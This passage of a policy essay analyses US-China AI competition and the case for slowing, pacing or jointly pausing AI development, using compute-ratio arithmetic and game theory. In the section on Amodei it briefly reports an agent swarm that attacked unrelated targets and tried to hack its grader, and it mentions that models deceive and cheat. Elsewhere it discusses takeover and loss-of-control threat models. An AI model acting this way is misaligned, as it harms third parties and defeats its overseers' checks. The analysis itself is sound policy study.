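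In 2024, Aschenbrenner granted that the Party might decide AI threatened it and impose "stifling regulation", but he would not count on it. His caution seems right on this evidence. A government that fears what chatbots say can censor them and still build more capable systems, which it may want all the more for surveillance.

The fear of losing control of the system is a better reason to expect Chinese restraint. Rulers who were sure they could control a superintelligence would see it as the best tool of repression ever made, but those who had doubts would be risking everything they had by building one. Even an obedient system might obey a rival faction. An elected leader expects to leave office anyway and so has less to lose personally. The premise therefore holds in a narrower form. Public pressure would bind the United States more than China, while China's restraint would depend on its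 leaders' own view of the danger, which outsiders would find hard to judge.

### What the holders actually reject

People who cite the risk of China taking the lead disagree about how much restraint they would accept. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, was among the most ambitious advocates of speed. In November 2024 it urged Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to acquire AGI, which it defined to include systems that surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. That definition comes close to superintelligence. A year later, in its reply to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, the American Enterprise Institute also presented China as the rival that a prohibition would not restrain.

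The argument became much more prominent in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and other technology leaders backed him. Trump, who at that point rejected any slowdown, called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "HOAX". He alleged a conspiracy against AI and data centres and said "the only one that is happy about it is China". He also wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which assumes that the winner gains a decisive advantage.

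Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with Trump and called slowing down "self-sabotage". Leavy sees two ways to win: reaching superintelligence first, or supplying the open-weight models, free for anyone to download and modify, that everyone else builds on. China already leads in open-weight models, and users downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan would damage both efforts, partly because nobody can recall an open-weight model after releasing it. The worry about open models applies less to a taboo that covers only superintelligence, since American companies could still release weaker models.

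House Speaker Mike Johnson objected only to a government-imposed halt. He told CNN that Congress could not declare a moratorium "because China will overlap us". Two days later he said companies should slow down if they wanted to, as Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) reports. He favoured independent auditors and more transparency from developers. He rejected an international regulator but expected Trump and China's president Xi Jinping to make commitments to each other.

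Bessent stated both parts of this position more emphatically. In early September he said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won, and that nothing else would matter if it pulled away. Later that month he said the labs could slow down "any time they want to". Brown reports that in October, when an interviewer raised AI executives' warnings that they could lose control of their models, Bessent answered, "Well, then they should slow down." Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, quote him as open to discussions with Beijing on "avoiding shared risks", although the administration had flatly rejected industry calls to slow down.

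Leaving the decision to companies is hard to reconcile with fearing any loss of the lead. If every leading American company chose to slow down, the lead would shrink just as it would under a moratorium of the same length. Johnson and Bessent could reply that companies know better than Congress when their own systems are dangerous, or that at least one company would keep going. In giving the first reply, they would accept that some loss of lead can be worth it. If the second is right, the companies' freedom to slow down would do little to reduce the danger.

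Trump's position softened somewhat in November, in an interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that Reuters covered in *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). According to a Chinese report of the interview, 凤凰网's *特朗普称AI风险可控 不介意设监管护栏但不愿落后中国* (2026), he offered to work with Democrats on safeguards, provided these safeguards did not leave the United States a distant second to China. It was still unclear what safeguards he had in mind.

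On 19 November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, and that he would oppose attempts to stifle it. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation, but IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House pool reports, gives the word as "robust". Only the first version would leave room for strong American rules. Trump was also using "super intelligence" as his administration's name for AI in general, so he was not defending superintelligence in particular.

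| Who | What they reject | What they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, September 2026 | Any slowdown | Control by the president |
| Trump, November 2026 | Rules that stifle AI or put the US far behind China | Some safeguards, not yet specified |
| Johnson | A government moratorium and an international regulator | Companies slowing down by choice, independent auditors, commitments between Trump and Xi |
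| Bessent | Losing the lead to China | Companies slowing down by choice, talks with China on shared risks |
| *Situational Awareness* | Relying on a treaty with China | Spending part of a large lead on safety |
| Anthropic | Letting China catch up | Safety dialogue with China |

### From "a Chinese lead is bad" to "any restraint is worse"

If all four premises are true, a Chinese victory would be terrible and an American halt would make one more likely. But whether racing is better than halting also depends on how dangerous racing is, which none of the premises covers.

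The comparison requires estimating how much a given act of restraint would raise the chance that China wins and how much it would lower the chance of losing control of AI. Restraint is worse only if it adds more expected harm from a Chinese win than it removes from loss of control.

The amount of restraint matters, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a Chinese victory would be as bad as a loss of control that caused human extinction, an assumption that strongly favors the objection. If the United States stopped permanently, the chance of a Chinese victory might rise by 50 percentage points. Stopping would then be disastrous, because the chance of losing control might not fall at all if China went on to build its own system with no more care. A three-month delay to test a dangerous model might raise the chance of a Chinese victory by 2 points and cut the chance of losing control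 by 3. The delay would be worth it, because it would reduce one risk by more than it raised the other.

The example also shows that the objection is strongest if Chinese developers are more careless than American ones, because an American halt could then make both disasters more likely. That is a powerful argument against a permanent halt that China ignores, but it does not apply to a short delay by a country that would still be ahead afterwards.

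Several of the statements leave out the second estimate, the risk of losing control of superintelligence. Johnson's remarks on a moratorium mention only the harm to national security from losing the edge to China. The commission's recommendation does not account for loss of control either. Bessent discusses the risk as a question of who should be liable. Liability can make a company careful about harms it would survive to pay for, but it does much less to prevent extinction, because no courts would remain to award damages.

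Aschenbrenner and Anthropic do weigh the danger of racing, and they reach more moderate conclusions. Aschenbrenner expects "extreme safety risks" when AI begins improving itself rapidly, and he says the leading country might have to delay by six months at a critical point. Anthropic warns that a close race would push companies to release models without careful testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. Both want a large American lead partly because it would leave time to be careful, so a government that refused ever to use that time would defeat one of their main reasons for wanting the lead.

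Trump's position in September was at least consistent, because if loss of control is a hoax, restraint has no safety benefit and isn't worth any sacrifice. When the *60 Minutes* interviewer asked whether the United States should accept AI's risks to stay ahead of China, he replied that the risks were manageable. He thereby conceded that they exist, but left open how much of the lead would be worth giving up to manage them.

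## The case for slowing down only as far as the lead allows

Dario Amodei, whose call for slower development set off Trump's attack, thinks American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of Chinese projects. Supporters of this approach, pacing within the lead, agree with Trump that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, but they would use some of the American lead to make AI safe.

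Pacing avoids the sucker's payoff as long as the country that slows down still finishes first, but it does less to address the worry about relative gains. A government that is very sensitive to relative gains, with a high *k* in Grieco's formula, would object to losing even a month of its lead. In Powell's account, pacing could still be acceptable as long as the smaller lead does not make force more attractive.

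### Amodei's proposal

In January 2026 Amodei still thought slowing down was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA*). By September he had changed his mind, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

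Amodei thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those faults directly. He believes that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.

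His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each leading company gives an outside team the kind of access an employee has. The team checks safety practices, reports incidents and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares its members to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.
2. Coordination among democracies. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
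3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that those governments comply.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The commitment involves little restraint, because a company can let evaluators in and still develop models at full speed. It is mainly useful because it would let others check a later promise to slow down.

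The slowing would start with coordination among democracies, which is much harder to arrange. According to Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), the companies would first have to agree on what counts as a paced rate, which they could define by model capabilities or by the computing power used to develop new models. They would then need a way to check compliance. The government would have to remove legal barriers to coordination and bind any company that refused to join, because a single major American developer that stayed out could leave the danger almost as high as before. Leicht and Singer also mention an argument that the president could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating.

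At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of development. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait itself and delay a pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training a model) by six weeks.

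Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. Only the first of these points concerns rivals, so he would presumably oppose a long halt even if China did not exist. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that safe development was possible.

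A week later Amodei sounded more open to a joint halt. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he thought a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries took part, but doubted that such an agreement would last. He also said that restraint by Anthropic or the American industry alone would not be enough.

### Building the brakes

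Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in his own name, examined the same problem six months before Amodei's first essay. His *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) divides safe development into three abilities: making each new level of capability safe, judging how much risk it carries, and holding development back when safety requires it, which he calls capability restraint.

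Carlsmith argues that safety work takes time, and that at some stage developers may need more time than a race allows. In his view, someone who admits that this could happen but rejects restraint in all circumstances is in effect planning for humanity to die in those cases. He thinks this gives governments a strong reason to start "building the brakes" by acquiring the ability to slow development before they know whether they will need it.

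Preparing to slow down gives up very little of a country's lead, which helps the case for pacing. A government can write the laws, train the inspectors and install the monitoring while its companies continue at full speed. It can then wait for better evidence about the danger before deciding how much of the lead to give up.

Carlsmith also expects brakes to be hard to use internationally. Inspectors can find large numbers of chips more easily than improvements to algorithms, and each improvement makes any hidden chips more powerful. Halting all progress ("red-lighting") is also simpler than approving further progress once it is safe enough ("green-lighting"). International evaluators might need to see the algorithms behind new systems before approving them, and rivals would not want to share those algorithms. Pacing by one country mostly avoids this problem, since American inspectors could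 examine American algorithms without showing them to anyone in China.

He also worries that restraint could concentrate power in a few hands or unwisely give ground to authoritarian regimes. Amodei's limit is meant to prevent the second outcome, but it can work only if someone knows how large the lead is.

### How large the lead is

Amodei wrote that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) objects that countries can lead in many things. The United States might have the best model for mathematics while China has AI working in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. The word "lead" is fairly criticized as ambiguous, but a government deciding how far to slow down needs to know specifically how long Chinese developers would take to match the most capable American models.

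In April 2026 Bessent estimated the lead at three to six months. In November Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), put it at six to nine months. These are two people's judgements, not measurements on a common scale, so the difference between them is not evidence that the lead grew over the summer. Either lead would be much shorter than the time it usually takes to pass a law.

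The lead in computing power is far larger. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the US share of total capacity at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of about 6.4 to 1. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gave a ratio of 10 to 1. The newest calculation is in Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought.

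| Source | Date | Lead in models | Lead in computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | May 2025 | – | About 6.4 to 1 |
| Astral Codex Ten | November 2025 | – | About 10 to 1 |
| Bessent | April 2026 | 3 to 6 months | – |
| Parrack | October 2026 | A few months | About 9 to 1 nationally, 3.5 to 1 between leading labs |
| Freedom Frequency | November 2026 | 6 to 9 months | About 7 to 1 |

Wang says the gap in computing power is still widening, and he expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. But the gap depends heavily on policy. American export controls keep the most advanced chips from Chinese companies, and Beijing adds to the shortage by pressing Chinese labs to buy domestic chips. China has plenty of electricity to power advanced chips if it could get them, having added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against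 roughly 200 in the United States. In one of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, the United States leaves loopholes in its export controls open and Chinese companies quickly catch up.

### What the computing power buys

Parrack argues that people who fear a slowdown should focus on the lead in computing power rather than the lead in models. A lead of a few months in models would soon disappear, but a 9 to 1 advantage in computing power should last for years. It also becomes more useful as AI takes over more research, because a country with more chips can run more experiments at once and more copies of its AI researchers.

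Parrack estimates that America's ninefold advantage in chips produces a smaller advantage in research speed. American computing power is spread over several companies, so the leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Extra computing power also does not speed up research proportionally, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He estimates that 3.5 times the computing power makes research about 1.9 times as fast when the two labs' models are equally capable.

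These two figures imply that speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power, since the square root of 3.5 is about 1.87. By that rule, doubling computing power speeds a lab up by about 41%, and halving it slows the lab down by about 29%.

To match the Chinese lab's speed, the American lab would need only as much computing power as the Chinese lab has. That is 1/3.5 of its own, or about 29%. It could put the other 71% into safety, security and serving customers without falling any further behind than it is today, which is to say not at all. (This result does not depend on the square root. Any rule that gave equal speed for equal computing power would produce it.)

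| Share of US lab's computing power spent on advancing AI | Speed compared with the Chinese lab | Months of Chinese progress added to the lead each year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | About 1.9 | About 11 |
| 57% | About 1.4 | About 5 |
| 29% | 1 | 0 |
| 14% | About 0.7 | About −3.5 |

The second row is close to one of Parrack's suggestions, that an American lab could devote twice as much computing power to research as its Chinese rival does. The lead would still grow, and the lab would have more than two fifths of its computing power left for other things. So a country with a large enough advantage in chips could slow down substantially without losing any of its lead in models.

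Parrack also doubts that sprinting is as fast as it looks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of these setbacks. That seems plausible for the accidents he lists, but one company's bad year is weak evidence about the whole industry, because we can infer little from it about how often careful developers would lose time in other ways.

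His last argument applies even if extra chips did not speed up research. If American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies, including several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker. He adds that if China put half its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for other uses as China would ((9 − 0.5) / 0.5). If three American labs each matched China's research computing separately, the United States would still have 15 times as much left.

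Parrack says his argument could fail if China responded by pooling its computing power in a single project. If the United States has nine times as much computing power as China, an American lab would need at least a ninth of the American total to match a project that used all of China's. A lab with a fifth would have 1.8 times as much as the Chinese project and, by the square-root rule, would be about a third faster. The American advantage would therefore shrink but not disappear, as long as American computing power did not become much more scattered.

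### How long a lead lasts

A slowdown can also go further and use up the lead in models. The further American progress falls below China's, the faster the lead shrinks. Suppose the lead is worth six months of Chinese progress. If American labs stopped, China would catch up in six months. If they moved at half China's speed, they would lose half a month of lead every month, and China would catch up in twelve. In general, a lead of *L* months lasts *L*/(1 − *s*) months, where *s* is American speed as a fraction of China's.

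| American speed compared with China's | 3-month lead lasts | 6-month lead lasts | 9-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| Half | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| Three quarters | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
| Equal | Indefinitely | Indefinitely | Indefinitely |

The difference between the columns is a good reason to be careful with the estimates. A government that believed Wang and moved at half China's speed would plan on at least a year before China caught up. If Bessent's lower figure were right, it would have six months, and it might not discover its mistake until a Chinese company released a better model.

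Amodei wants an extra year or two, but if a slowdown can be no longer than the lead, an American lead of six to nine months seems to rule that out. On Parrack's calculation, the United States could still gain part of that time. Suppose that superintelligence is twelve months of Chinese progress beyond the best American model, and that China is six months behind that model. China would need eighteen months to get there. American labs working 1.9 times as fast would need just over six, so they could take nearly a year longer than necessary and still get there first. If they were no faster than the Chinese labs, they would need twelve months and could add only six.

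The rest of the time would have to come from slowing China down. According to EconoTimes, the measures Amodei has in mind include controls on chip exports, limits on the copying of American models, national regulation and faster adoption of safeguards by the labs. He described one or two additional years as the optimistic scenario, a more cautious claim than in his September essay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, all three meant to restrain China.

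This arithmetic assumes steady speeds. If AI began improving itself very quickly, the first lab to reach that point could gain more in a month than it had in the previous year. Slowing down just before then would help safety the most but also put the lead at greatest risk, because a small error in estimating China's position could decide who got there first.

### Theft and copying

A country can use its lead to slow down only if the lead is real. Chinese companies can shorten the American lead by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough chips can use to run the model. They can also learn the secrets of how American labs train their models, or use distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Parrack accepts that China might close much or all of the gap overnight in these ways, and he calls a lead without better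 security "functionally illusory". He also says that the leading labs are not on course to protect themselves against a hostile state and would probably need the government's help.

Some evidence suggests that copying already matters. If American labs were working 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones, their lead would grow by about eleven months a year, but no recent estimate puts the whole lead above nine months. The lead may be smaller partly because the speed advantage is new, since AI has only recently begun to do much of the research. Parrack's figure also applies to labs with equally capable models, and a lab in front has to discover things that a follower can learn from it. But Wang says that Chinese engineers have used distillation to stay close behind, so copying probably also helps explain why the lead isn't larger.

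Whether this counts against pacing depends on how much of China's speed comes from copying American labs. If Chinese labs keep up mainly through their own research, they are faster than Parrack's estimate suggests, and an American lab that cut its research to 29% of its computing power would soon fall behind. If they keep up mainly by copying, they will slow down when American labs do. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that a domestic slowdown would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. This is a good but partial reply, because copying can only bring a follower level with the leader. A Chinese project would still need its own research to pull ahead, and outsiders find it hard to see how large that research effort is.

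Theft also makes racing less attractive. A spy takes whatever the lab has built, so a lab that races ahead with poor security gives the thief a more powerful model. Parrack points out that pacing would allow time to improve security. A sensible government would therefore secure its labs early in the slowdown, before it had used up the lead it would need after a theft. If China did steal a model, it would still have to run it on its own chips, and it would have about a ninth as many.

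Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, regards distillation as a commercial complaint that Amodei presents as a threat to national security. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in stopping it. But if American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over Chinese models allows, anything that shortens the lead matters, whoever profits from preventing it. Shultz is more persuasive in disputing Amodei's claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" the risks that Chinese projects would run, since OpenAI had just admitted to more cases of worrying behaviour by its models. A lead held by careless companies improves safety only if they use it to slow down.

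### If algorithms matter more than chips

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less computing power to train than outsiders had estimated. This seems to weaken an argument that rests on a 9-to-1 advantage in chips, because people can carry good ideas across borders and a lab with better ideas may need far fewer chips.

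The main reply is that labs need chips to find the ideas. Researchers have to test many possible improvements, and most of those tests use computing power even if the final model does not need much. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had already made this argument about the efficient Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 (CNAS, 2025). Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Because Parrack's estimate concerns the speed of research, it can still hold given Kaplan's finding, while a comparison of the largest training runs could not.

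Kaplan's finding affects how a government should slow development. A limit on the size of training runs would miss progress in algorithms, as Aguirre's fixed cap would. Larsen and Dean propose a cap on the share of its computing power that a company uses to make AI more capable, including on experiments (*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, 2026). Companies would publish how they use their chips, and an independent auditor would check the figures.

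In Larsen and Dean's example, a company starts by devoting 64% of its computing power to advancing AI. Suppose it had to cut this to 15% while the leading Chinese lab stayed at 64%. With 3.5 times the Chinese lab's total computing power, the American company would still have about 0.8 times as much for advancing AI, and under the square-root rule it would move at about 0.9 times the Chinese lab's speed. A six-month lead would then last around five years. This is encouraging for anyone who favours pacing, but it combines two rough models. If the American computing advantage were half as large, the same cap would cut the company's speed to about 0.64 times the Chinese lab's, and the lead would last less than a year and a half.

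### Whether the lead is long enough

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think this would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking over. Their colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, make the same objection to Amodei. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that bringing the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. The group would rather pause at once and seek an international deal.

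Lifland estimates that Amodei's own measures would cause modest delays. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every improved model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if it applied throughout the period of rapid progress. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks would gain only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue, although Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates this gain. These figures are medians from very uncertain forecasts. If they are even roughly right, Amodei has proposed using much less than the lead he says is available, and Anthropic has so far used almost none of it.

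Amodei has to answer that safety work will pay off quickly. He thinks that today's models teach researchers a great deal, and that careful choices can make the risks "very small". Carlsmith adds that AI systems may do much of the alignment research, though he stresses that they would need time too. Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about how fast the risk falls with each added month, and nobody has good evidence on this. Someone who thinks that safety needs ten years can still welcome the first six months of a slowdown, but cannot accept the rule that American companies should speed up again when the lead runs out, however dangerous their systems are by then.

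At that point a government that has paced itself faces the same choice as before between racing and stopping alone, but its rival has caught up and both sides have more powerful AI. Global coordination is supposed to spare it that choice. Yet Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and Amodei accepts slowing down only if China stays behind. Salib thinks the United States must be prepared to use threats to bring China to a mutual deal. Without such pressure, the United States would probably have to offer China something closer to equality.

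## The case for stopping together, or stopping first

A slowdown of several years is possible only if the rival slows down too, because the American lead is only months long. Critics often treat supporters of conditional restraint as if they wanted one country to stop alone. Scott Alexander's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, mocks this. One speaker proposes that the United States and China both stop training new systems, and the other keeps replying that China will race ahead in the meantime. The first speaker would rather discuss the real difficulties, such as the chance that China would refuse, or agree and then cheat.

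Supporters of conditional restraint have to show that each country would be better off if both stopped than if they raced. They also have to explain how one could stop first without giving the other an advantage.

### Why the reasons for racing are also reasons to stop

Katzke and Futerman argue for a joint stop by starting from what their opponents believe. They ask what must be true for a race to make sense, and what else would follow if it were true. They take no position on how likely developers are to lose control of superintelligence.

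In their view, a race makes sense only on two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive strategic advantage. Its abilities would have to improve suddenly, because rivals could match or disrupt gradual improvement. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because the United States could not dominate a country that can still destroy American cities. The second assumption is that governments put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do, since without that understanding they would have no reason to race.

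If both assumptions are true and an American project is close to success, China's leaders would see it as a threat to their country's survival. They would have to act before it succeeded, since no defence would work afterwards. They might attack American data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, gambling that Washington would not answer a limited strike with a nuclear one. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI races in which the countries that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

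They consider three conditions that might let the United States race without provoking an attack and find that none of them justifies racing.

| What might keep China from attacking | Why this does not help the case for racing |
|---|---|
| China does not realise what superintelligence could do | Then China is not racing, and the United States has no need to |
| China does not know how close the American project is | The project's data centres, energy use and supply chains would be very hard to hide |
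| China thinks it has a good chance of winning | Then the race is so close that the United States has no time to spare for safety |

Spying creates a similar problem. If China can steal American research, it can keep up, and the United States gains little by racing. If strict security prevents the theft, China has more reason to attack the American project. That security would probably also concentrate the project in fewer places, making it easier to destroy.

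The second danger is loss of control, which would be both worse and more likely if superintelligence gave its builder a decisive advantage. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. To be decisive, the system would also have to outclass all other advanced AI of its time, which suggests that it would have improved extremely fast. Control methods that worked on weaker systems might then fail before researchers could develop new ones, and a race would push researchers to make AI more capable rather than more controllable.

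The third danger is concentrated power. The few people who control a system that could defeat foreign armies could also use it against their own country, which would make a coup much easier. Supporters of a race usually say it would protect democracy from authoritarian rule. Katzke and Futerman reply that a government racing to build superintelligence would have to work quickly and in secret, leaving the public and the legislature little chance to decide who should control it.

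A state has to get past all three dangers to win. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of war is 10%, the chance of then losing control is 10%, and the chance that the winners then make themselves permanent rulers is 20%. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65%. A government that raced at those odds would be accepting a 35% chance of disaster to avoid a world in which neither side had superintelligence. It would probably prefer that world if it could trust its rival to stop too, which is why Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma.

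Their argument is strongest against people who expect a sudden and total victory. Someone could argue instead that superintelligence would bring a large but not decisive advantage. The danger of war would then be smaller, but so would the harm from coming second (the sucker's payoff). This reasoning does not cover every case. China might gain enough power to coerce the United States for decades, but too gradually for anyone to risk a war over it.

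The assumption that governments are well informed seems weaker. A government can believe in the prize and dismiss the danger, as Trump did in September. Leaders who think this way see a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the true payoffs are. Katzke and Futerman have shown what an informed government should want, but supporters of a joint stop would still have to convince both governments of the danger.

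### Dangers that do not require a decisive weapon

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions. Their "triple risk" consists of being overtaken by a rival, setting off a war and losing control of AI. The first is easy to forget in a debate about whether to race. At most one country can win, and if the United States races, it might only encourage China to speed up and get there first.

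On their account, war could break out even if superintelligence never defeated nuclear deterrence. Military AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A country losing ground might let machines decide when to launch its missiles, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. Governments also cannot count AI the way they count planes or missiles, so two rivals could each believe they were stronger. One of them might enter a confrontation without knowing the other had already hacked its systems.

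Leaders might also fear that a rival's AI would soon find their submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that nothing could penetrate. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could prevent this, even against superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues answer that even a mistaken fear could make leaders quick to fire in a crisis.

Even someone who doubts that superintelligence would be decisive has reason to worry about a race. A taboo on superintelligence would remove only some of the dangers of a race, because governments could still automate their missile forces or misjudge each other's strength with the much less capable AI that the taboo would permit. But a joint stop could reduce the fear that one side will suddenly leap ahead.

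In the usual realist picture, a state with a decisive advantage could replace anarchy with a hierarchy and put itself at the top. The third risk Rendall and colleagues raise is that an AI system outside human control might take that place instead.

Their advice is more cautious than a call to stop. They want the United States to work on safety and to avoid provoking a race that China does not yet appear determined to run. This is a mild form of unilateral restraint, since an American president could drop the winner-takes-all language without giving up any of the country's lead.

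### How one side could start

Even if both governments want a joint stop, each may wait for the other to go first. During the Cold War, the psychologist Charles Osgood addressed this problem in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He suggested that one superpower could reverse the arms race the same way the two had built it up, with one side taking a step and the other responding.

In Osgood's method, called graduated reciprocation, one side announces that it wants to reduce tension and then makes a series of small concessions that the other can check. It announces each step in advance, invites the other side to respond, and carries the step out on schedule without requiring an agreement first. If the other side responds in kind, the next step can be larger. If the other side takes advantage, the first responds just firmly enough to undo the gain and remains willing to try again.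 Throughout, the first side keeps enough military strength to survive if it has misjudged its rival.

In AI, the lead could partly fill the role that Osgood gave to military strength. The table uses invented steps to show how a government with a lead worth six months of Chinese progress might apply his method and limit its losses.

| Announced step | Lead lost if China does not respond |
|---|---|
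| Publish how the leading American labs divide their computing power | Almost none |
| Delay each lab's next large training run by six weeks | A few days, if Lifland's estimate for Anthropic holds for the other labs |
| Run AI research at half speed for two months | One month |
| Stop AI research for two months | Two months |

If China ignored the third step, the government could cancel the fourth and would have lost little more than a month. It would lose half of its lead only if it carried out the whole list with no response. But very small steps might not persuade anyone. Chinese officials could easily mistake a six-week delay for an ordinary business decision, which is one reason Osgood wanted each side to announce its steps and explain their purpose. A post on the forum LessWrong, *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, similarly proposes a phased slowdown for companies, in the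 style of reciprocal arms control.

Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) gives some support to this approach. Axelrod invited specialists to submit computer programs that would play a prisoner's dilemma against each other 200 times in a row. In each round, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other got nothing. The winner among the 14 entries was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. After publishing the results, Axelrod held a second tournament with 62 entries, and tit for tat won again.

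Tit for tat always cooperates first, but it risks very little by doing so. Against a program that always defects, it gets nothing in the first round and 1 point in each of the other 199, so it loses 199 to 204. Two players using tit for tat get 600 each. Axelrod concluded that successful programs were never the first to defect, punished defection promptly, forgave it once the other player cooperated again, and were easy for others to understand.

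His result carries over to AI only while no single round can decide everything. Tit for tat is also vulnerable to mistakes. If two players both use it and one wrongly believes that the other has defected, they can go on punishing each other in turn until another mistake breaks the cycle. More patience helps, but other players can exploit it. Axelrod found that a program that waited for two defections in a row before retaliating would have won the first tournament. When someone entered it in the second, it finished 24th because other programs exploited it.

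### Pause, negotiate, resume

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to begin with a much bigger step than Osgood would have recommended. Under its plan, as Lifland describes it, the country would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

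This proposal makes restraint conditional but includes a first move, and its fallback is to slow down only as far as the lead allows. The group never asks the United States to let China win. It disagrees with Amodei about whether to pause at all, and about whether a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small without an international deal.

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends, but does not predict, an agreement it calls Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Developers would make all AI research public, which would let other countries see what was happening, and dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the leaders. Each side could also destroy the other's computing power if the deal broke down.

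Under Plan A, the United States would give up its lead, which is the plan's answer to Salib's objection that China will not accept permanent second place. An American government with a high *k* in Grieco's formula would find giving up the lead very hard to accept. The AI Futures Project thinks the lead is less valuable than it looks, because it expects the winner of a race to be only slightly ahead and unlikely to slow down for safety. Even if the winner's systems obeyed, a tiny group of people would control the world's only superintelligences for some months, which is much like Katzke and Futerman's third danger.

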